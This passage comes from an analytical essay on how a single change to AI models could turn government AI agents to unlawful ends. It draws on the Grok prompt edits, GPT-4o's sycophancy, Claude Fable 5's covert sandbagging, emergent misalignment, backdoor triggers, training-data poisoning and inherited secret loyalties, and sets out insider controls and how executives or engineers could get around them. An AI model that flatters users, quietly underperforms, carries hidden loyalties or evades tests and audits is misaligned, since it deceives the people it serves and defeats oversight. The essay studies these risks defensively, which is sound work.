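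In the second version, an existing statute lets the ministry set the order of appointments. The minister privately tells an administrator to prioritize people who seem most likely to return to work soon. This might save public money, and a government lawyer could defend it, but people with lasting illnesses would wait longer without knowing why. A law-following AI agent would probably comply, but among 10,000 human officers, someone would probably ask about the legal basis or tell a journalist.

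The democratic argument does little to support the minister here, because voters cannot judge a policy they have never heard of. The ministry could publish the ranking the same afternoon with almost no delay. Publication would also make the ranking easier to challenge, just as the calculation of Dutch students' travel expenses became easier to challenge after a court saw how the software did it.

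In the third version, the minister wants to win an election. An administrator secretly moves 10,000 claimants in closely fought districts to the front of the queue, perhaps under a label such as "regional need". Those claimants wait half a week on average instead of five weeks. Everybody else waits half a week longer, which hardly anyone would notice. The favoured claimants are unlikely to complain, and may think the government has become more efficient.

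Supporters of all four views could accept the first version, and all would condemn the third. They would still disagree about who is most likely to stop the third. Human officers might expose it, but those who supported the minister's party might help carry it out. A model might refuse if it could tell what the label meant.

### Whether delay has value when an order is lawful

People who value the need for many willing staff think some delay is useful even when an order looks lawful, because nobody may know for certain whether it is until a court decides. Comey waited more than 15 months for her ruling. If a court took that long to rule on the minister's private ranking, the ministry would already have ranked about 670,000 claims. Backdated payments could compensate some claimants, but not someone whose health had worsened in the meantime.

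Supporters of quick redirection answer that officials can delay good orders as easily as bad ones. An officer who dislikes immigrants can stall a lawful increase in their benefits, just as a more principled colleague can stall a purge. Slow officials also prolong the previous government's mistakes, whereas a ministry could update its AI workforce to correct an unlawful ranking on the day a court rules against it.

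But legislatures can also create delay, without relying on reluctant staff. The economist Roger Noll and the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Barry Weingast argued in 1987 that legislatures make agencies announce their plans early so that politicians can respond before a policy is settled. A legislature sets this delay in advance for every government, while reluctant officials choose which orders to slow down.

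Parliament could require the ministry to publish any new ranking two weeks before the agents apply it. In the first version, families with disabled children would then wait about two and a half weeks on average, compared with one week without a notice period and five under the old order. The delay would hurt the people parliament meant to help, and supporters of quick redirection could reasonably ask for exceptions in emergencies. But claimants and courts would have two weeks to find a mistake before it affected anyone. The notice period would do nothing about the secretly partisan ranking, because the minister would never publish it.

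## What single changes have done to AI models in use

The minister's secret ranking works only if an administrator can change the agents precisely enough that nobody notices. People on all sides of the argument assume this kind of change is possible, but they rarely say how precise or lasting it would be. The best public evidence comes from chatbots, because millions of people see their answers and the companies have had to explain failures.

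### Edits to Grok's instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which answers people in public on Musk's social network, X. In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X and what instructions it was following. Its system prompt turned out to include the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone and that Musk was not involved (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He also said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. The company removed the line after people complained.

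The line in Grok's prompt worked badly even while it was in place. Euronews (2025) quotes an archived conversation in which Grok answered that it lacked the data to be sure, but that Musk was "a notable contender". Grok also revealed the instruction because a user asked, much as a benefits officer might leak an improper order to a newspaper. This was possible partly because xAI left its prompts open to users, whereas a ministry could tell its AI agents to keep theirs confidential.

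The next edit came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. For a few hours that day, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory that Musk has often helped publicise. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), one such reply went to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. Another went to a user who had asked about a picture of a dog. Aric Toler, a *New York Times* reporter, first documented the pattern.

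xAI said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, but it "was circumvented", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes. xAI restored the earlier prompt. It also promised to publish its prompts, tighten the review and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

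On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that this was a side effect of the edit, because the temporary prompt reportedly included a general instruction to distrust "mainstream narratives". xAI did not say whether the edit and Grok's Holocaust remarks were connected.

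No independent evidence supports xAI's account of who made these edits, and both edits suited Musk. Even if the account is true, it is not reassuring. In February, one employee acting alone changed what Grok told everyone who asked. In May, after the first edit had embarrassed the company, someone bypassed its review process and did the same. xAI has not said whether it was the same person. Colleagues undid both edits quickly, but only after people outside the company had noticed them.

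According to PolitiFact, xAI told Grok over the 4 July holiday weekend to treat viewpoints from the media as biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Musk had promised for weeks to fix what he saw as Grok's deference to the press. Then, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to the software around Grok accidentally restored some old instructions. Over the next 16 hours, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic replies, sometimes when nobody had raised the subject. xAI eventually switched Grok's replies off.

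The company's engineers then experimented with the instructions to find which were responsible. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the lines they blamed. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. Grok therefore answered like an extremist in a thread full of extremists. None of the lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and a marketing department could have written any of them. An instruction to "be firm with doubtful claims" might likewise have effects that a benefits ministry didn't expect.

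### Political slant and loyalty to Musk

The *New York Times* measured the effect of the authorised edits by putting 41 questions from a political survey to Grok under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. For example, The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that Grok under the May prompt declined to answer without neutral statistics when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. After the "politically incorrect" instruction of early July, it named the left.

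By 11 July the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a *Times* passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). Musk wanted a less "woke" chatbot, but the answers to perhaps 14 of the 41 questions moved the other way. xAI introduced the "politically incorrect" line by 6 July, withdrew it after the Hitler episode, issued new instructions on 11 July and restored an earlier prompt on 15 July.

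The slant also had a limited reach, because the edits applied to one product and did not change the model's weights. xAI sold businesses a version of Grok without these instructions, and it gave much more neutral answers to the same questions.

A political slant is different from loyalty to a person. A model with a conservative slant gives conservative answers about tax whether or not they help Musk, whereas a model loyal to Musk would favour him when his interests conflicted with someone else's. The February edit came closer to loyalty, since it shielded two named people from criticism. A less visible change may have followed. In early March, Euronews found that Grok "unequivocally" named Musk as the biggest spreader of disinformation. By April, The Decoder reports, tests no longer produced that criticism, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Further training or some other adjustment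 on xAI's servers might explain the difference. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about such controls.

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, deferred to Musk, though nobody seems to have planned this. The programmer Simon Willison asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok 4 searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel". Willison (2025), in *Grok*, found nothing in its instructions about consulting Musk. His best guess was that the model did so because it had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI.

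The behaviour was also erratic. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok 4 compared the arguments at length instead. Another user reported that it had looked for Grok's own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". On 15 July, xAI confirmed Willison's explanation and added an instruction that answers must not come from the "stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

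*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper on hidden allegiances, cites a deployed model that "systematically" consulted one individual's views on some politically sensitive queries. If that means Grok 4, "systematically" is too strong. Grok 4's behavior also doesn't fit the term "secret loyalty", because a secret loyalty needs somebody to create it and Grok 4 displayed its searches to anyone who looked. The episode is still a concern for governments, because an agent that can tell which ministry runs it might look up the minister's speeches before deciding a doubtful claim, without being told to.

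### Changes made in training

Unlike the prompt edits, OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, changed the model's weights. During training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April 2025 update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI thinks that this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

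An update to GPT‑4o made the model flatter people, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April, when ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, users' complaints and OpenAI's monitoring had made the problem clear. Staff edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

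The update had done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it because of the other results. OpenAI had no test for flattery, although its Model Spec discouraged flattery. It has since said that it will add such tests, let behaviour problems block a launch and announce even minor updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

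The flattering model stayed loyal to its users, though it favoured their wishes over their interests. The case is relevant because a change in temperament reached most of a vast user base within two days, and the people who made the change were unaware of its effect.

A less serious case, discovered in 2025, took much longer to fix and continued into 2026. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175 percent more often than before. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which the company had trained with a reward for playful language. The reward happened to favour metaphors about creatures. In 76 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, it tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words.

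Nerdy produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins, so these were nearly 80 times as common in a Nerdy response as in any other. As training made them more frequent under the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI also reused some of the model's own answers as examples for later training, which passed the habit on. The company retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training and had the same habit, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress it in Codex, its coding tool.

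The model's goblin references lasted about six months, although OpenAI's staff were looking for them and found them funny. They were easier to detect because staff could count how often the word appeared. If a reward had instead made the model slightly less generous to people who write poor English, OpenAI would have had no obvious word to search for.

### A hidden limit on Claude

Anthropic made the most precise of these changes, and the only one that its makers both authorised and meant to be invisible. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, deliberately gave weaker help with building advanced AI systems and did not tell users it was doing so. For other restricted subjects, such as biology and hacking, it handed the request to a less capable model and told the user.

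Willison (2026) preserves the original description, which Anthropic has since replaced. The company said it might change the prompt, use steering vectors (which adjust the model's internal activity as it runs) or add a small set of specially trained weights. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. Anthropic's stated motive was safety. Its *System Card* (2026) says the company fears speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards.

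Users learned of the limits from a paragraph in that 319-page document, not from noticing bad answers. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the reaction was furious. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere. On Howard's reading, Fable 5 favoured its developer over the paying customer. Anthropic would say it was protecting the public, and both could be true.

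Anthropic apologised within about a day and promised that Fable 5 would tell users whenever it handed such a request to a weaker model. According to its explanation, which Willison (2026) quotes, a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. A hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. The same reasoning would appeal to a minister, because claimants cannot adapt to a rule they do not know exists, and the rule can cover exactly the people the minister has in mind.

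The System Card reports that prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, and that Anthropic monitored for the resulting signs of distress until the launched version showed no increase. Engineers with time to test a hidden change can evidently remove some of the symptoms that would reveal it.

The table sets out the seven cases, relying mostly on the companies' own accounts.

| Case | Layer changed | Who made the change | How long it lasted | Who noticed | How the company reversed it | What it altered afterwards |
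|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok shields Musk and Trump, February 2025 | System prompt | One employee, deliberately but without approval | Unclear, but brief | Users who saw the prompt | Deleted the line | Nothing reported |
| GPT-4o flatters users, April 2025 | Further training | OpenAI; the flattery was an accident | About five days | Users and staff | Edited the prompt, then restored the old version | Tests for flattery; behaviour can block a launch |
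| Grok and "white genocide", May 2025 | System prompt | One employee, deliberately, avoiding review | Hours | Users and reporters | Restored the old prompt | Published prompts, stricter review, constant monitoring |
| Grok praises Hitler, July 2025 | Surrounding software, which revived old instructions | xAI; the praise was an accident | 16 hours | Users and staff | Paused replies, removed the old code | Reworked the system, published the new prompt |
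| Grok 4 consults Musk's views, July 2025 | No known edit | Apparently nobody | At least four days | Users who read its searches | Added lines to the prompt | Further monitoring |
| ChatGPT's goblins, 2025–26 | Further training | OpenAI; the habit was an accident | About six months | Users and staff | Removed the reward, filtered the data, added an instruction | New tools for auditing behaviour |
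| Fable 5's hidden limits, June 2026 | Several possible, including prompt and added weights | Anthropic, deliberately | About a day before the company gave way | Readers of the System Card | Replaced them with visible limits | Users see each switch to a weaker model |

Prompt edits took effect at once and disappeared almost as fast, while the effects of training took longer to remove. OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update in a day only because it had kept the previous version. It couldn't do the same with GPT-5.5 because it had no version without the goblin references.

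### Training on different written principles

Unlike these cases, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, set out to give a model a new set of values and measure the result. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults to represent the country by age, gender, income and region, leaving out people who had never heard of generative AI. The participants proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275 rules.

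They then chose rules that people with different outlooks could accept. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and each rule's score was the share of one group likely to agree with it multiplied by the share of the other. A rule with 90 percent support in one group and 80 percent in the other would score 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723. A rule with 99 percent support in one group and 50 percent in the other would score only 0.495. The researchers kept enough rules to cover 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic was using for Claude.

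Finally, Huang and colleagues used the same method to train one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, and on contentious topics it was more likely to reframe the issue positively than to refuse. The two lists of principles overlapped by about half, so the experiment did not compare opposite philosophies. The researchers also could not directly measure how closely either model followed its principles.

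Equal scores on language and mathematics are good news for anyone who wants the public to have a say, but they would be a problem for a ministry checking a new version of its agents. A model can acquire different values without becoming less competent, so the ministry will not detect the change if it tests only whether the agents still calculate payments correctly.

In 2023, some participants wanted the AI to "report illegal activity", but the researchers rejected the suggestion because a chatbot could not report anything. An agent with access to email could, so the suggestion now looks more relevant. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out that Anthropic's 2026 constitution does not mention the experiment.

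### Narrow training with broad effects

Jan Betley and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with code that had security holes, without mentioning them. On eight questions the researchers had selected, all unrelated to programming, the trained model gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

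This is mildly encouraging for claimants, because a change with such side effects would be crude enough to notice. Suppose somebody trained the ministry's agents to reject valid claims from one ethnic group, and the agents began to give ugly answers on other topics at the same rate. A tester who asked ten suitable questions would have an 89 percent chance of seeing at least one ugly answer, if the answers were independent.

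Two of Betley's other results are less encouraging. The broad effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, although the code was the same. The effect seems to depend on whether the examples look like wrongdoing, so an unfair ranking with a respectable label such as "regional need" might cause few side effects. The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. It gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal without it, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have seen little sign of the problem.

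Later work has found the effect in many models, but it varies widely. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe it as broad but uneven across questions. They tried different training schedules for one narrow task and found none that clearly reduced the general damage while teaching the task equally well. This suggests the side effects are hard to avoid just by adjusting how the training runs. They also found that the model's internal activity before the narrow training could partly predict which questions the model would go wrong on afterward. A developer could use such predictions to find damage, but someone else could use them to anticipate where an inspector would look.

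The damage may also be easy to repair. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to bring a misaligned model back to normal. That helps an honest developer, but someone who had introduced a bad habit might use the same method to remove its side effects. Nobody has shown that the habit itself would survive the retraining.

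### The changes that nobody noticed

The table includes only cases that somebody noticed, so it is bound to over-represent clumsy changes. Strangers could compare Grok's answers because they appeared in public, but claimants do not see each other's letters. If an agent rejects a valid claim with a polite and plausible explanation, the claimant has no way of knowing that a neighbour with the same illness got the money.

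Fable 5 shows how small a deliberate change can be. In an office that handles 10,000 claims a week, 0.03 percent is three claims. An auditor who picked 1,000 of that week's claims at random would have about a 27 percent chance of including any of the three, and would then have to recognise that something was wrong with it. A plan to lose the complaints that might embarrass the minister could affect that few cases, though a plan to reject every claim from an ethnic group could not. Practice Fusion's opioid alert was far less discreet and still ran for about three years.

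No one knows how many quiet changes have succeeded, for much the same reason that historians cannot count the professions that quietly complied. But there are reasons not to assume that many are in place. A hidden change has to survive the next update, and the people who make it have to keep quiet. The *Times* results also suggest that even an owner with full control of the prompt can struggle to move a model's opinions in one direction.

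Most of these cases also involved chatbots saying things, not agents taking actions. Nobody has yet been caught using a single update to turn a workforce of AI agents to an unlawful plan, and an agent might refuse to carry out an order even if a chatbot with the same weights would repeat a slogan. But making the update would be administratively easy, as it was for the xAI employee who changed a chatbot alone.

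## Controls on who can change a model inside the company that makes it

The xAI employee who edited Grok's instructions in February 2025 to shield Musk and Trump could do so without anyone's approval. Suppose an engineer at the company that supplies the ministry's agents wants to train them to lose complaints that would embarrass the minister. The engineer needs training examples of this behavior, access to the training system, and a way to put the new weights on the servers that handle claims. A company can organize its work so that each of these requires help from colleagues, or at least gives them a chance to notice.

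### Getting a change approved

The simplest control is to require a second person to approve a change before it runs. The company can also separate duties, so that one team prepares the data, another runs the training and a third releases the result. Forethought recommends this separation in its report on coups, with different human teams in charge of different stages even after AI can do all the work. IAPS wants several people to authorise each release and to record what tests they ran and how they expected the model to behave. If the agents later start losing complaints, an investigator can at least use those records to show that nobody approved that behaviour.

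Requiring a second person to approve a model change gives little protection if the engineer requesting the change can choose the approver. Suppose the engineer has one accomplice among the 100 colleagues who could approve it. The engineer would simply choose the accomplice, but if software picks the approver at random, the accomplice has only a 1 in 100 chance of being chosen. The engineer could keep withdrawing and resubmitting the request until the accomplice is chosen, so the system has to record those attempts.

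Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes controls the company had adopted by May 2025. To access model weights, employees must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Their access expires automatically. Some code changes need extra reviews, and engineers must sign their changes cryptographically, which makes it hard to submit code under a colleague's name.

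Anthropic designed these controls mainly to stop thieves from copying the weights, whereas the engineer wants to change them. The company also left "sophisticated" insiders out of scope, defining them as people who have standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. That presumably includes many of the people who train the models, and anyone in the engineer's position.

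A company also cannot simply keep its researchers away from training. Forethought points out that they constantly adjust models for experiments, and that any of these adjustments could produce a model that violates the company's specification. The company can let them experiment fairly freely if it guards the step where an experimental model is released to customers.

### Records and training data

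An engineer who can edit the log can delete the evidence. Write-once storage prevents this by letting people add entries but not alter or remove them. IAPS recommends it for training data as well, with copies in several places.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a goal of having central records of all the company's critical AI development by January 2027. Anthropic plans to use AI to search these records for signs that insiders, attackers or the models themselves have manipulated training. The company evidently did not yet have complete records when it listed its goals in October 2026.

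The records should also show where each training example came from and, if a model wrote it, which model. Reading the examples is not enough, because a very small number of bad ones can compromise a model. IAPS cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents planted a backdoor in models of quite different sizes. If a company's filter catches 99.9 percent of such documents, an outsider would have to put about 250,000 of them on the web for 250 to get through, while an engineer who can add documents after the filter needs only 250. Those documents might look harmless to a reviewer, but they would stand out if they had no recorded source.

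Anthropic also tried checking a sample of its later-stage training data and rewards against Claude's constitution. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. A recent repeat again found nothing. Stopping was reasonable if the aim was to find accidents, but a sample was unlikely to catch a careful insider. If an insider hid 250 examples among ten million, reviewers who read 1 percent of the data would see two or three, and would still have to recognise their purpose.

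### Signing the approved weights

Even if the approved model was trained honestly, somebody could train a disloyal one separately and put it on the servers in its place. To make this detectable, software calculates a short code, called a digital fingerprint, from the whole set of weights. Changing even one weight almost certainly produces a different fingerprint. The approvers sign the fingerprint with a secret key, and the servers load only weights that have a valid signature.

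Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, suggests that leading developers test their trained models for hidden aims but do not reliably stop anyone from swapping a model already in use. If so, a swap is probably the easiest way to get a secretly loyal model into service, because the substitute could skip the tests. Anthropic has since made some progress. By October 2026, it had built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights, and it had begun signing the text that passes between its internal systems. The signing had caught one rare, harmless fault.

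A signature proves only that the weights are the ones people approved. If the engineer taught the model to lose complaints before the approvers signed, the servers will still load it. Fingerprints are also of little use during training, when the weights change constantly. Editing the system prompt, as happened with Grok, doesn't change the weights' fingerprint, so the company has to sign the prompt separately.

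### Testing and releasing the new version

Before release, testers can compare the new version with the old one. They might give both the same 1,000 complaints, changing only the name of the politician each complaint would embarrass. If the old version loses two complaints whichever politician is named, and the new one loses two about the opposition leader but 20 about the minister, the difference needs an explanation. A subtler loyalty would probably pass the test. If the new version lost only one extra complaint in 5,000, a test of 1,000 would have about an 18 percent chance of including even one extra loss.

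Testers also have to think of the right name, and the beneficiary might be a donor they have never heard of. IAPS doubts that testing behaviour alone will uncover backdoors or sophisticated loyalties. It wants developers to examine the weights as well and to repeat the tests at several points during training. Anthropic already does some of this. Its automated assessments measure how closely models follow the constitution, and its recent system cards include evidence from inside the models.

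The company can then release the new version in stages, to a few customers first and to the rest if nothing goes wrong. That gives people a better chance of noticing a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, though it may not help them notice three lost complaints.

Anthropic's own staff are usually the first users of its models. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) says that the company deployed Claude Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, and that staff used it for research, security and training other models. Internal use is a sensible way to find ordinary faults, but it would give a secretly loyal model access to the company's most sensitive work before any customer had seen the model. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review process before internal deployment, which should help if the reviewers look for secret loyalties. Companies also monitor models after release, which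 may catch some of what the earlier checks miss.

### A lone employee, a chief executive and a government

These controls look much weaker when the person who wants to change the model runs the company, or can give it orders, than when an engineer is acting alone.

| Control | Lone employee | Chief executive | Government that compels the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several approvers | Strong, unless the employee can choose or fool them | Weak; the executive can promote or dismiss them | Fails if they obey the order |
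| Restricted access | Strong against most staff, weaker against those who train models | Weak; the executive can demand an exception | Fails; the company grants the access |
| Write-once records | Strong; they show who did it | Useful if other people hold copies | Useful later, unless the government keeps them secret |
| Data origins | Strong against unexplained examples | Weak; the examples can have an official source | Fails for the same reason |
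| Signed weights | Strong against a swap | Weak if the executive controls the key | Fails; the company signs the new weights |
| Loyalty tests | Good against crude changes | Weak; the executive can choose the tests or ignore them | Fails; the company already knows the result |
| Staged release | Gives others time to notice | Weak; the executive can shorten it | Fails if the order sets a deadline |

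IAPS says senior executives are harder to stop than other insiders because they can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the people who review them. Forethought adds that a chief executive might demand unmonitored access to save time or reduce legal liability, so it argues that security should hold even against the most senior insiders. This would mean that nobody could grant exceptions alone, and that several people would keep copies of each fingerprint where the chief executive could not replace every copy.

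Someone also has to be able to say no to the chief executive. The *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary safety policy that Anthropic (2023) has revised many times, added a modest check of this kind in April 2026. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from management, may now request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. This lets the trustees question the company's overall risk management, but they don't approve individual model updates.

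Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but still thinks they would reduce the danger. Some people seize power only when it is easy, and a chief executive who has to dismantle three controls first may never try. The leader would also have to explain removing them. That is easier if the controls slow everyone down, so controls that impose little burden are more likely to survive.

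A government is harder still to stop, because these controls work only while the company wants to prevent tampering with its model. Forethought expects that heads of state could demand access on grounds of national security, and that employees would find it hard to prevent this. If the company complies, the approvers will approve the change, the records will be accurate and the servers will load the authorised weights. The controls can still make the order harder to keep secret, because they increase the number of people who know about it.

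Laws meant to make AI safer could add to the pressure on companies to change whom their models serve. Two bills before the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would let cabinet secretaries use emergency powers over AI companies. An official who can order a model to stop cannot necessarily order the company to change whom the model serves, but the threat of a shutdown might persuade the company to do so.

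### The company's own staff

A chief executive who wants a disloyal model still needs engineers to build it, and any of them might refuse or tell someone, as the officers in the benefits ministry might. Forethought judged in April 2025 that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing, partly because the training took a lot of technical work.

All full-time employees at Anthropic can read its full safety roadmap, including the parts it withholds from the public, so they may notice if the company quietly drops a goal. Anthropic's policy also bans retaliation against people who report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The ban offers little protection to someone reporting the chief executive, but it is better than no protection.

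Automating AI research would remove many of these people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on how far this has gone. Between February and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general request, while people supervise and approve the result. About 30,000 agents were working in the company at any one time. Software flagged roughly 100,000 records of their work each week, and people read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000.

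People still make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues worry that their approval could become a formality. They cite a trial in which researchers secretly told AI agents to favour a particular option, and the people the agents were helping chose it 86 percent of the time, though some would presumably have chosen it anyway. A company could measure the problem by slipping flawed proposals in among the real ones and counting how many the approvers reject. US airport security similarly projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images. To test whether approvers catch changes to a model's loyalties, the company might include an update that makes the model favour a politician.

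Pistillo and colleagues worry about agents that develop bad aims by accident, but a chief executive with bad aims would benefit from the same loss of human attention. Suppose each engineer who learns of a plan independently has a 5 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that every engineer keeps quiet is 0.6 percent with 100 engineers, but 90 percent with two engineers and many agents, assuming the agents don't refuse to take part.

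Forethought wants employees to keep their influence over AI development even after it becomes possible to replace them. That will slow development, because people are already the slowest part of the process. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for human input, and a company that kept its people would fear losing to one that did not. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. Amodei's reason was safety in general, but a limit that applied to every company would also make it easier for each to keep enough engineers to notice a disloyal update.

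### Loyalties that pass to later models

If AI agents build the next model, they could also make it loyal to the same person. Forethought imagines a chief executive who orders an obedient AI workforce to give the next model a secret loyalty. Without any further orders, that model helps to build its successor and passes the loyalty on, until the army is using one of its descendants.

A model can influence its successor if it writes training examples, grades answers, writes code or helps with the tests. Anthropic's February report lists poisoning future models' training data among the ways its models could cause serious harm.

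The training examples can look harmless. Dave Banerjee, a co-author of the IAPS report, describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to prefer owls and then had it write sequences of numbers. A second model, trained on those numbers, also came to prefer owls, although the data did not mention them. The preference passes on only if both models start from the same base model, so a developer could reduce the risk by using examples written by a model with a different base.

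A loyalty that a new version inherited from the old one would get past most of the controls. Honest engineers would approve the new version, and its signature would be valid. Testers who compared the two versions would find no difference, because both would lose the same complaints. They would need to compare the new version with a different model, preferably one from before the loyalty began or from another company.

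The loyalty might also fade. If it had an 80 percent chance of surviving each new generation, it would have only a 33 percent chance of surviving five. A capable model that tried to pass the loyalty on could probably improve those odds, but it would also have more to hide. Forethought's 2026 note suggests that ordinary tests of behaviour could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of that time, though not necessarily in later ones. Anthropic's August report rates the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" as low. Banerjee thinks the danger depends on whether developers can reliably train in a disposition that others cannot detect. He finds this plausible but is fairly unsure.

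### Making reversals fast and changes of loyalty slow

All these checks take time, and some fixes are urgent. When somebody finds a way around the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons, Anthropic aims to strengthen them within days to weeks, and a month of approvals would leave the gap open during that time.

The ministry would have the same problem. Suppose an update makes its agents wrongly reject 2 percent of the 10,000 claims they handle each week, or 200 claims. If the repair needs three weeks of review, another 600 people lose their money in the meantime. If staff can restore the previous version within a day, about 30 do.

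A company could therefore let two people on duty restore any approved version immediately, but require every check and a waiting period of perhaps 30 days before anyone changes whom the model serves. This rule would have allowed OpenAI's return to the earlier GPT-4o. The engineer would also gain little from the fast route, because it only restores weights that other people have already examined.

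AI companies can tolerate delay when they want to, even though thirty days is a long time in their industry. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic put off its newest model by at least six weeks over safety concerns. Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a delay to training, while CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a delay to release. Amodei, the chief executive, said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. A delay at the chief executive's discretion does much less to constrain him than a fixed waiting period would.

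The rule fails if the old version is itself flawed. A loyalty may have entered several versions ago, or, as with ChatGPT's goblins, the company may have no clean version of the new model to restore. A minister might also want to restore a version from before the agents learned to refuse unlawful orders, so the company would have to remove such versions from the approved list, and someone would have to control that list.

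Some urgent repairs require a new change to the model. The company could allow a temporary fix that expires after two weeks unless it passes the full review. This would limit the damage from a change falsely presented as a fix, but two weeks might still be long enough to cause serious harm if an election took place during that time.

The hardest part is deciding which changes affect loyalty. The person who proposes a change has an incentive to call it a bug fix, and may believe it is one. OpenAI, for example, did not foresee that training on users' ratings would encourage flattery. If the company treats every change to the weights as a possible change of loyalty, nearly all its work will slow down and its managers will soon grant exceptions. Reviewers from another team could decide which changes need the slower review, using it by default when they disagree, but they would still make mistakes.

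Waiting also helps only if somebody who might object knows about the change. Anthropic promises to update its public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version, so the public could learn of a change in Claude's principles up to three months after it took effect. For waiting to help against a change in whom the model serves, the company would have to publish the change before deploying it.

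## Outside checks on changes to a model

Claimants, customers and courts can't read the approval records of a model's developer. They depend on what the developer publishes, what it lets auditors examine, and what contracts and statutes require it to disclose.

### Comparing published versions

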